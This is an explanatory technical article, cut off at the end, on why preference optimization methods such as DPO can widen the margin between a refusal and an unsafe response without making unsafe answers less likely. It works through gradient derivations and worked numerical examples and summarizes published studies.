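# Why a wider preference margin can fail to make unsafe responses less likely

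## Preference pairs, the margin, and what it leaves open

Preference optimization methods train language models on comparisons. A human or machine rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes that answer more likely relative to the worse one. Developers use these methods to make models more helpful and safer. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) describes them as the common approach to safety training, in which models learn to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the better answer is usually a refusal and the worse one a set of instructions.

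Most methods in this family try to widen the gap between the probabilities of the refusal and the unsafe instructions. Ideally, the refusal becomes more likely and the instructions less likely. But the gap also widens if both become more likely and the refusal gains proportionally more, or if both become less likely and the instructions lose proportionally more. The training loss can therefore improve without the model becoming safer.

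### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole response:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Longer responses have very small probabilities (about 0.00003 for a hundred tokens at 0.9 each), so researchers work with the natural logarithm instead. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The difference between two responses' log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If one response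 is twice as likely as another, its log-probability is about 0.69 higher, regardless of how likely the two responses are.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response becomes less likely, others become more likely. Refusals and unsafe answers can each be worded in thousands of ways, and each wording has its own small share of the total probability.

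### From demonstrations to comparisons

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses. The loss for each example, −log p(y | x), depends on a single response y and falls only if that response becomes more likely.

The next stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ that the rater judged better, and a rejected response y⁻. The better response is not necessarily the safer one. In the data used in *BSO* (2026), the preference label reflects helpfulness, and each response has a separate safety label. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) describes a method called SafeDPO that reverses a pair when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards a pair when both are unsafe. After this kind of cleaning, a typical refusal-training pair has a refusal as its chosen response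 and one particular unsafe text, the logged unsafe response, as its rejected response.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model to give every response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, including matches between sports teams. It sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ (now two whole responses) at

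P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between zero and one. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and it makes no difference whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. Training picks the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed copy of the model, usually the one that came out of SFT. This copy is the reference model.

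Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized reinforcement-learning problem has an exact solution. If q is the best possible model for a given reward, p₀ the reference model and β a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, then

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

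where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Put the model in training, p, in the place of q, and the result is a loss for a single pair:

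L = −log σ( β × { log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] } )

Training minimizes the average of L over all the pairs in the dataset, with no sampling of new answers along the way.

### A loss that depends only on a difference

Rearranging the part in braces makes its structure easier to see:

[log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)] − [log p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p₀(y⁻ | x)]

The first bracket is the margin, the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. The second bracket is the reference model's margin, which stays fixed during training. The DPO loss therefore depends on the model only through its margin, and falls as that margin grows. Adding any number k to both log-probabilities gives a margin of (log p(y⁺ | x) + k) − (log p(y⁻ | x) + k), in which k cancels, so multiplying both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call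 this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a fixed amount per prompt to a reward function is harmless in their setting, because it changes neither the preferences nor the best model. Their proof concerns a shift applied to every possible response, which disappears when the probabilities are made to add up to one. A training pair contains only two of those responses. If their log-probabilities change by the same amount and those of the other responses do not, the model's behaviour changes while the loss for that pair stays the same.

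Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to how the drift penalty is computed. They split the ideal DPO loss into a term that uses the preference labels and a drift penalty that keeps the model near the reference model. The penalty removes the slack left by the margin when it is computed over all responses, but the usual implementation computes it only over the labelled pairs, so the slack returns. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) similarly show, in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose drift penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. On either account, the loss for a pair does not tie its two responses to all the others.

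### Three models with the same loss

Suppose a model starts with probability 0.20 on the chosen refusal and 0.10 on the logged unsafe response, and that this starting model is also the reference model. (Real probabilities for whole responses are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.) Training then raises the ratio of the refusal's probability to the unsafe response's probability from 2 to 8. The table shows three ways this can happen, with β set to 1.

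| | Chosen refusal | Logged unsafe response | Ratio | Everything outside the pair | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Refusal up, unsafe text down | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Both down | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Both up | 0.88 | 0.11 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

A different β would change 0.22, but it would change it equally in all three rows. Multiplying 0.40 and 0.05 by 0.2 gives the "both down" row, and multiplying them by 2.2 gives the "both up" row.

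In the case where both responses become less likely, the model gives the refusal it was trained on less than half as often as before, and the total probability of responses outside the pair grows from 0.70 to 0.91. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that probabilities sum to one, so lowering both responses raises the total probability of responses outside the pair. In the case where both become more likely, the model gives the trained refusal 88% of the time, but the logged unsafe response is also more likely than it was before safety training.

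Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one constraint on two unknowns. They also note an asymmetry that is only partly visible in the table. Upward movement has a ceiling because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one. At a ratio of 8, the unsafe response can reach at most one ninth, about 0.11, so a rise from 0.10 looks trivial here. A lower starting point leaves more room. In their example, the preferred response rises from 0.02 to 0.40, while the rejected response doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

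The DPO loss sets no lower limit on the probability of either response. A model that assigns 0.0001 to the refusal and 0.000000001 to the unsafe text has a ratio of 100,000 and a loss close to zero, much lower than any trained row in the table, although 99.99% of its answers lie outside the pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, for a simplified case where every response has its own parameter and no response appears in two pairs. In that case, some of the models that minimize the DPO loss put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the training data. A larger β slows the approach to such a model but doesn't change which models minimize the loss.

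This matters because training does not reliably raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues described the DPO update as doing both, but D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that this is one of several possibilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found the other two, in which both probabilities rise or both fall, in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses on held-out pairs. The margin grew throughout, while both log-probabilities trended upward in one case and downward in another. The two responses share the model's parameters, so an update meant to change the probability of one usually changes the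 other's as well.

Later work has confirmed the pattern. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the three routes as the basic ways a margin can grow and observes that DPO often makes both responses less likely. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2, an open-weight model from Google, on safety preferences, the chosen responses became markedly less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO.

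### One unsafe text and all unsafe answers

The loss contains the probability of one unsafe response. A person who sends a dangerous prompt could get any unsafe response, so safety depends on the total probability of all the unsafe responses the model could give. The probability of the one response in the loss can fall while this total stays the same or rises.

If we assume only that the chosen refusal is safe, we can use the table to bound the total unsafe probability. Even in the textbook outcome, where the refusal rose and the unsafe text fell, this total could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.60, depending on how much of the probability outside the pair belongs to unsafe responses. Where both fell, it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.92. Where both rose, it must lie between 0.11 and 0.12, so the only outcome in which the logged unsafe response became more likely also has the lowest upper bound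 on unsafe answers overall.

Suppose that before training, other unsafe texts made up 0.20 of the 0.70 probability outside the pair. With the rejected response's 0.10, the total unsafe probability was 0.30. When the chosen and rejected responses fall to 0.08 and 0.01, 0.21 of probability moves to other texts. If it all goes to differently worded refusals, the total unsafe probability drops to 0.21. If it all goes to other unsafe texts, the total rises to 0.42. The loss is 0.22 in both cases. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

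Two failures can therefore occur even as the margin widens. The logged unsafe response may become more likely, or it may become less likely, as intended, while other unsafe answers become more likely, possibly by enough to raise the total probability of an unsafe answer. A developer can detect the first failure by tracking the two log-probabilities separately during training, which adds almost no computation because the loss already requires both. The second is harder to detect because the other unsafe answers don't appear in the pair, so someone has to sample answers from the trained model and judge them.

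### Why refusals differ from summaries

For some uses of preference data, it is tolerable and occasionally even useful that the loss leaves open whether each response becomes more or less likely. Suppose a pair contains two summaries of a news article, one good and one mediocre. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine chosen responses that would score 8 out of 10 and rejected ones that would score 6, used to train a model whose own answers usually score 9. Making the chosen response more likely could make that model worse. It would be better to make both less likely, so that the model keeps writing its own summaries. Yuan and colleagues also concede that the right direction is unclear when both responses come from models still in training, as they did in early RLHF work. The ratio of the two probabilities is enough if the goal is only to rank two summaries.

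When a preference pair consists of a refusal and a set of burglary instructions, we know in advance that training should make the instructions less likely, whatever happens to the refusal. The refusal can become less likely too, since a differently worded one would serve as well, but the probability it loses must not go to unsafe answers. In use, the model samples one answer rather than comparing two, so a total unsafe probability of 0.11 means that about 11 in 100 requests get an unsafe answer. Users can also try again. At a total of 0.01 per attempt, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer, no matter how many times likelier the refusal is than the instructions.

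Safety evaluations therefore measure the answers a model produces. Cherednichenko and Klypa report the attack success rate, the share of malicious prompts that produce an unsafe answer, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 on disallowed content mainly measure whether the output breaks the company's policy. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often disallowed content would appear in traffic resembling real use. Anthropic reports rates of harmless responses and over-refusal for its Claude Opus 5 model.

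## How one training step can raise or lower both responses

A training step on one pair changes the model's parameters, often billions of numbers. The log-probabilities of both responses depend on these parameters, so both change. In the formula Yuan and colleagues derived for these changes, the change in the refusal's log-probability depends partly on the unsafe text, and vice versa.

### Deriving the two changes

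The gradient of a log-probability is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Here g_w is the gradient for the chosen response and g_l is the gradient for the rejected one (w and l stand for winner and loser). The fastest way to make the chosen response more likely is to move the parameters in the direction of g_w, and the fastest way to make the rejected response less likely is to move them against g_l. DPO adds these two movements.

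Let d be the amount by which the model's margin exceeds the reference model's. The DPO loss for the pair is then −log σ(βd), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

−β σ(−βd) × (g_w − g_l)

Gradient descent multiplies this by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters. The parameters therefore move by

C × (g_w − g_l), where C = η β σ(−βd)

C is always positive. For a small step, the change in any log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the step. (To take the inner product of two lists, written a·b, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. It is positive if the lists point in broadly the same direction and zero if they are at right angles. The inner product of a list with itself is its squared length, ||a||².) This gives

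change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × (||g_w||² − g_w·g_l)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C × (g_w·g_l − ||g_l||²)

Yuan and colleagues call the shared term, g_w·g_l, the source of gradient entanglement. If it were zero, the chosen response would become more likely and the rejected one less likely, each at a rate set by its own gradient. Chen and colleagues found that the term is typically positive in fine-tuning, mostly because the two responses share wording and context. A positive term counteracts both changes, pushing the chosen response's likelihood down and the rejected one's up.

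Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in the margin:

C × (||g_w||² − 2 g_w·g_l + ||g_l||²) = C × ||g_w − g_l||²

The squared length of the difference between the two gradients cannot be negative, so to first order the margin cannot shrink. It stays the same only if the two gradients are identical. Otherwise the loss falls, regardless of whether each response becomes more or less likely.

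### Which way each response moves

The signs of the two changes depend on how g_w·g_l compares with the two squared lengths:

- If it is smaller than both, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls.
- If it is larger than ||g_w||² but smaller than ||g_l||², both fall, and the rejected response falls further.
- If it is larger than ||g_l||² but smaller than ||g_w||², both rise, and the chosen response rises further.

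The worst combination, in which the refusal becomes less likely and the unsafe response more likely, is impossible. It would require an inner product larger than both squared lengths, but an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, which is at most the larger of the two squared lengths.

The same fact gives a partial guarantee, which *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) states in terms of gradient size. The probability of the response with the longer gradient always changes in the direction the developer wants. If that response is the chosen one, the refusal must become more likely, but the unsafe response may too. If the rejected response has the longer gradient, the unsafe text must become less likely, but the refusal may also become less likely.

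The angle between the gradients determines how much their lengths must differ for both responses to become more likely or both less likely. Chen and colleagues rewrite the conditions with the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. Under DPO, with a positive cosine, the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely as long as the longer gradient is no more than 1/cosine times the length of the shorter. At a cosine of 0.5, one gradient can be up to twice as long as the other before both responses change in the same direction. At 0.9, a difference of just over 11% is enough.

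### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with C = 0.1, g_w = (3, 0) and g_l = (1, 0.5). The squared lengths of g_w and g_l are 9 and 1.25, and their inner product is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 3. The log-probability of the chosen response rises by 0.1 × (9 − 3) = 0.6, and that of the rejected response rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1.25) = 0.175. Since e^0.175 is about 1.19, a step meant to discourage the unsafe response makes it about 19% more likely.

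Swapping the two vectors makes both responses fall. The third row of the table shows a pair whose gradients have nothing in common.

| Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0.5) | +0.6 | +0.175 | +0.425 |
| (1, 0.5) | (3, 0) | −0.175 | −0.6 | +0.425 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | +0.4 | −0.025 | +0.425 |

Suppose the refusal starts at a probability of 0.20 and the unsafe text at 0.10. In the first row, these probabilities change to about 0.36 and 0.12, and in the second, to about 0.17 and 0.05. The margin alone would show the same progress in all three rows.

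In both the first and third rows, the difference between the gradients is (2, −0.5), so the parameters make the same move, (0.2, −0.05). The first row's gradients are the third row's with (1, 0) added to each. This common part cancels when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other, so it doesn't affect the parameter update. But it adds 0.2 to the change in both log-probabilities, which is enough to turn a small fall in the unsafe response's log-probability into a rise. In other examples, the common part pushes both responses down. The loss has no term that would correct either shift.

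### Why the push fades

The step size C contains the factor σ(−βd), which shrinks as the margin d grows. Training starts from the reference model, so d is 0 and the factor is 0.5. With β set to 1, the factor falls to about 0.01 once the ratio of the refusal's probability to the unsafe text's has grown a hundredfold. The pair then moves the parameters about one fiftieth as far as it did at the start, if the gradients are unchanged. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin has to rise by 46 for the factor to fall that far, which is less than half a unit per token over a response of a hundred tokens.

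This fading is sensible because the model has little left to learn about the ranking from a pair it already separates well, and more of the training goes to pairs it still gets wrong. But d measures only the gap, which is a problem for refusals. If the ratio has grown fourfold, the factor is 0.2 (with β at 1), whether the refusal's own probability has doubled to 0.40 or dropped to 0.08. If the ratio had grown from 2 to 100,000, the factor would be 0.00002, and DPO would have almost stopped training on that pair, however rare the refusal still was.

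In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this premature gradient saturation and show that the effective learning rate falls exponentially as the margin grows. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful prompts paired with safe and harmful responses. They then placed the opening of a harmful answer before the reply and measured how likely the model was to continue with the safe response. After DPO, the safe tokens were less likely in that position than in the original model. Saturation alone can't explain this drop, because a shrinking gradient would leave the probability of the safe tokens unchanged. Something else must have lowered it, such as the overlap with the rejected gradient or the effect of other training pairs.

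A refusal can also remain rare after its probability rises sharply. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to teach refusal to a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each training pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer that the model itself had produced. After 153 steps of DPO with β at 0.1, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly. The training software's reward for the chosen response was +0.85, which was 1.03 higher than the reward for the rejected response. If these rewards follow the usual definition, β times the change in log-probability from the reference model, then the refusals' log-probabilities had risen by 8.5 on average and the harmful answers' had fallen by 1.8.

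Both responses moved in the correct direction in this run, and the typical refusal became nearly 5,000 times more likely. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts, and Menezes and colleagues report that its freely generated answers had not changed at all. A refusal with a starting probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only five in a million after such a rise. They point out that the training measurements compare two fixed texts, while in use the model has to generate a first token, and this model strongly tended to comply. Saturation was not yet the obstacle, because a reward gap of 1.03 leaves the factor at about 0.26, roughly half its starting value.

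### What happened on Reddit summaries

Yuan and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, with DPO for about 5,000 steps. On the TL;DR summaries, both responses became more likely under Mistral, most clearly towards the end, and less likely under Llama-3. In both runs, the likelihoods of the two responses also rose and fell at the same steps over short stretches.

The Mistral result is less clear than this suggests. Yuan and colleagues later compare nine losses on Mistral and write that DPO tends to make both responses less likely. Both descriptions might fit if the probabilities fell early and climbed late, but the run would then be weaker evidence that DPO leaves the rejected response more likely than it was at the start.

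All nine losses sometimes moved both responses in the same direction. R-DPO, a variant that corrects for response length, tended to lower both. Four of the others (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF) include a term that directly favours the chosen response, which strengthens the upward push relative to the downward one. According to the more general version of the formulas, the chosen response should therefore rise more easily, and the rejected one may rise with it.

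Chen and colleagues later saw this happen with CPO. They trained several models on general preference data and compared losses that depend on a single margin with losses that have a separate term for each response. DIL-BCE, which has separate terms, moved the responses apart. DDRO also has separate terms but failed to move the responses apart on Pythia-2.8B, so separate terms don't guarantee this result.

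| Study | Model | Loss | Movement of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | DPO | Both down |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B | DPO | Described as up in one place and down in another |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mistral 7B | R-DPO | Both down |
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | DPO, IPO | Often both down |
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | CPO | Sometimes both up |
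| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | DIL-BCE | Apart |

### Why a joint fall is more common

With DPO, a joint fall is more common than a joint rise. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows both log-probabilities dropping after a model moves from SFT to DPO. Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected gradient is often longer than the chosen one. When it is, the conditions above rule out a joint rise but allow a joint fall.

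Part of the reason lies in how a model scores every candidate for the next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If a token has probability p, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p as its score increases. The rate is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95, and 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05. Unlikely tokens therefore tend to have large gradients. SFT has usually made text like the chosen response fairly likely, and DPO then makes the rejected response even less likely, which increases its gradient further.

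*Rethinking DPO* reaches a similar conclusion from the shape of the logarithm. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 widens the margin by 0.69, while raising the chosen response's probability from 0.20 to 0.25 widens it by only 0.22. The rejected response can therefore come to dominate the training even when both responses move as intended.

### Has the logged unsafe response ever risen?

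The clearest danger in the formulas is that both responses can become more likely, because safety training then raises the probability of the text it was meant to suppress. Yuan and colleagues present this as a safety risk, but their evidence comes from summarization experiments. No later experiment appears to have shown that DPO makes the unsafe response in the training data more likely during refusal training.

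The nearest result comes from SFT. *ORPO* (2024) reports training OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The rejected responses also became more likely, sometimes more likely than the chosen ones. The derivation above explains why. An SFT step moves the parameters along g_w alone, so the rejected log-probability changes by the step size times g_w·g_l and rises whenever g_w·g_l is positive. In the two-parameter example, with a step size of 0.1, SFT would raise the rejected log-probability by 0.3. DPO also pushes the rejected response down, which reduces the increase to 0.175.

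A training step can make both responses more likely even when the chosen one is a refusal. This requires a long chosen gradient, a short rejected one and enough overlap between them. A model that complies readily plausibly meets the first two conditions, since the refusal is unlikely and the unsafe answer is likely, particularly if the model wrote it. The Manacá run fits this description. The two first-order changes add up to C × (||g_w||² − ||g_l||²), so a positive sum points to a longer chosen gradient, and in that run the sum was about 8.5 − 1.8 = 6.7. The harmful answers still became less likely on average, presumably because the overlap was too small, but an average can hide individual pairs in which both responses rose.

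So far, a rise in both responses' probabilities is a derived possibility with some support from summaries and from SFT. There is much more evidence for a fall in the chosen response's probability, including from Cherednichenko and Klypa's safety training of Gemma-2.

### Where the approximation gives out

The formulas hold for very small steps. The gradients change during a larger step, so the approximation can be loose, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. It can even predict impossible probabilities. If the refusal in the two-parameter example had started at 0.70 instead of 0.20, the predicted rise of 0.6 in its log-probability would have taken its probability to 1.28. The result that the margin cannot shrink also holds only for small steps, because a large enough step can overshoot and shrink it.

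Real training also combines many pairs in each step (32 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues). The chosen response of pair i then changes by roughly the sum, over every pair j in the batch, of

C_j × g_w,i · (g_w,j − g_l,j)

where C_j is the step size for pair j, scaled for the size of the batch. Only one term in this sum comes from the pair itself. The others can be positive or negative, so a pair's margin may shrink even when the average loss improves.

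The influence of other pairs matters more as training goes on, because the factor σ(−βd) shrinks first for the pairs that are easiest to separate. Sasaki and Sato (2026) measured this in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, using GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They added up each pair's factor over training. Early on, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total, which is close to an even split. After 1,000 passes through the data, far more than developers normally use, the top tenth accounted for 40–44%. They also found such a concentration within three passes in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their simplified model, which keeps the gradients fixed, a small set of hard pairs eventually determines the direction of the update. An easy refusal pair could therefore contribute almost nothing to the update while the hard pairs keep changing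 the probabilities of both its responses.

Chen and colleagues, like most developers, trained with a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step separately for each parameter and carries over some momentum from earlier steps. With rescaling alone, a step on a single pair still could not shrink the margin. But rescaling changes which parameters count most in the overlap, so it can change whether the two responses rise or fall. With momentum, even the margin can shrink, because each step partly follows gradients from earlier batches.

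Chen and colleagues therefore use the continuous-time version of their formulas to derive whether each response's probability rises or falls, without trying to predict a whole run. These directions can also change during training as the gradients change. In some of their experimental runs, the two probabilities moved in the same direction at first and in opposite directions only after an early stage.

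## Why the two responses' gradients overlap

Whether training moves the probabilities of a refusal and an unsafe text in the same direction depends on how much their gradients overlap, as measured by the inner product g_w·g_l. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner product has one term for each pair of a token from the chosen response (the refusal) and a token from the rejected one (the unsafe text). Two 100-token responses have 10,000 such pairs, and each term can be positive or negative.

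### Two responses of one token each

The simplest preference pair sets one token against another, such as "Yes" against "No". Raising the model's score for one token makes that token more likely and every other token less likely. If four tokens are equally likely, the gradients with respect to their four scores are

chosen: (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)

rejected: (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25)

The inner product of the two gradients is −0.25, and each gradient's squared length is 0.75. By the formulas for a single training step, the chosen token's log-probability rises by C × (0.75 + 0.25) = C, and the rejected token's falls by C. Both changes are larger because the overlap is negative.

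The last layer of a language model computes each token's score as the inner product of two lists of numbers. One is the hidden state, h, which the rest of the network computes from the text so far, and the other is the token's output vector. Yuan and colleagues analysed a model in which h stays frozen and only the output vectors change. If the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, the inner product of the two gradients is −||h||²/M, and each gradient has squared length ||h||² × (M − 1)/M. The chosen token must then become more likely and the rejected one less likely.

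The even spread isn't essential. Razin and colleagues proved that with a frozen hidden state, the chosen token never becomes less likely, whatever the probabilities are. Its log-probability changes in proportion to

||h||² × (1 − p_w + p_l)

where p_w and p_l are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. This cannot be negative.

### Responses that share words

Longer responses to the same prompt usually have words in common. Yuan and colleagues therefore also studied pairs that are identical except for one token in the middle. They simplified the model further by treating the scores at each position as the parameters, so that a change to the scores at the fifth position, say, affects both responses. One DPO step then has a different effect on each part of the chosen response:

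- Before the differing token, nothing changes, because the two responses have identical gradients there and DPO subtracts one from the other.
- At the differing token, the chosen log-probability rises in proportion to 1 + p_l − p_w.
- After the differing token, the shared words become less likely.

The fall in the last part depends on an assumption from Pal and colleagues' 2024 work on the DPOP loss. The assumption is that the model assigns each shared word a probability at least as high after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and each alternative word a probability no higher.

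For example, the chosen response might be "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one "Negative sentiment", with only one possible alternative to "sentiment" as the second word. If "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the gradients of its log-probability with respect to the scores of "sentiment" and its alternative are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.2). They point in the same direction, but the rejected response's gradient is larger because the model predicts "sentiment" less confidently there. DPO adds the chosen response's gradient and subtracts the rejected one's, which changes the scores by (−0.1, 0.1) and lowers the log-probability of "sentiment" by 0.02 in the chosen response and 0.04 in the rejected one (all multiplied by the step size).

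A loss of 0.02 is small compared with the gain at the differing token, which is 1 if "Positive" and "Negative" are equally likely. But the gain shrinks as the model learns the distinction. Once "Positive" has a probability of 0.95 and "Negative" 0.05, the gain is only 0.10. Six shared words that each lose 0.02 outweigh it, so the whole chosen response becomes less likely. If the shared words were more likely after the rejected token instead, they would become more likely in both responses.

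A shared opening is more harmful in a real model than in this simplified one. The two responses' gradients on the opening cancel exactly, as *TAB-PO* (2026) also notes, so the update comes entirely from the tokens at and after the first difference. But that update also changes parameters that affect the opening's probability. Yuan and colleagues show that, for pairs that differ only in their last token, the last token's probability moves in the right direction but the whole response's probability may not, and that a longer shared opening makes this failure more likely. Because the gradients cancel, DPO also doesn't directly raise the probability of an unlikely word in the shared opening.

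### Sentiment labels in four formats

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI. Each prompt was a short message such as "1 week to my Birthday!" The chosen response gave the message's true sentiment, and the rejected response gave the opposite one. After SFT, they ran DPO on four versions of the data that differed only in the answer's wording.

| Format | Chosen response to a positive message | Chosen log-probability | Cosine between the two gradients |
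|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Rose | Soon negative, and stayed so |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Fell | Positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell further | Positive and higher |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | Did not rise | Examined token by token |

In the last format, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" opposed each other. The gradients of the words the two responses shared were much more alike, and some pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1.

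The results match the predicted directions but not the exact condition for a fall. In both suffix formats, the chosen response became less likely even though the measured inner product was, according to the formulas, too small to cause this. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Interactions between pairs may also have contributed, since every answer in this dataset is right for some messages and wrong for others. However, that was equally true of the single-token answers, which became more likely. The experiment is good evidence that shared words increase the overlap and that more overlap goes with a larger fall, but it doesn't show that the formulas can predict when the fall begins.

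### Why matching words is not enough

Two tokens whose gradients have a high cosine can still add little to the overlap if those gradients are small, as they are for tokens the model predicts confidently. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tokens add almost nothing to a response's summed gradient. Stock phrases therefore contribute little to the overlap, even when they appear in both responses.

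The same word can also play different roles in the two responses. In an arithmetic example from Dutulescu and colleagues, the rejected answer contains a wrong "2", and the chosen answer has a correct "2" elsewhere. A method that matches words without their context would treat the wrong digit as shared content. Dutulescu and colleagues instead take the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response, and weaken the penalty on tokens where that product is high. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, this method scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Those benchmarks don't measure refusal, but the gain suggests that the overlap does some harm in ordinary preference training.

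### The CHES score

Hidden states reflect context, so they offer a way to compare responses without computing gradients. Razin and colleagues use them to predict likelihood displacement, their name for a fall in the chosen response's probability while the preference loss improves. Their measure is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ||H⁺||²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, one state per token, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score starts with the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻, which measures how much the two responses' hidden states overlap. It then subtracts the inner product of H⁺ with itself, so that two identical responses score zero. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1) and H⁻ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10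 = 4. If H⁻ is (1, 2) instead, the score is 5 − 10 = −5.

The CHES formula has the same form as the condition from the previous section, where the chosen response's probability falls if g_w·g_l − ||g_w||² is positive, but it uses summed hidden states instead of gradients. The theorem behind CHES shows when this substitution is reasonable.

Razin and colleagues assume that training can move each hidden state freely, as if it were a parameter of its own. Two responses with different first tokens then have only two things in common: the hidden state directly after the prompt and the output vectors. The gradient of a token with respect to the output vectors combines its hidden state with an error vector, which has 1 in the position of the actual token and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. The overlap between two positions is therefore the inner product of their hidden states multiplied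 by a coefficient α, which is the inner product of their error vectors and lies between −2 and 2. Adding up all the positions gives a rate of change for the chosen log-probability proportional to

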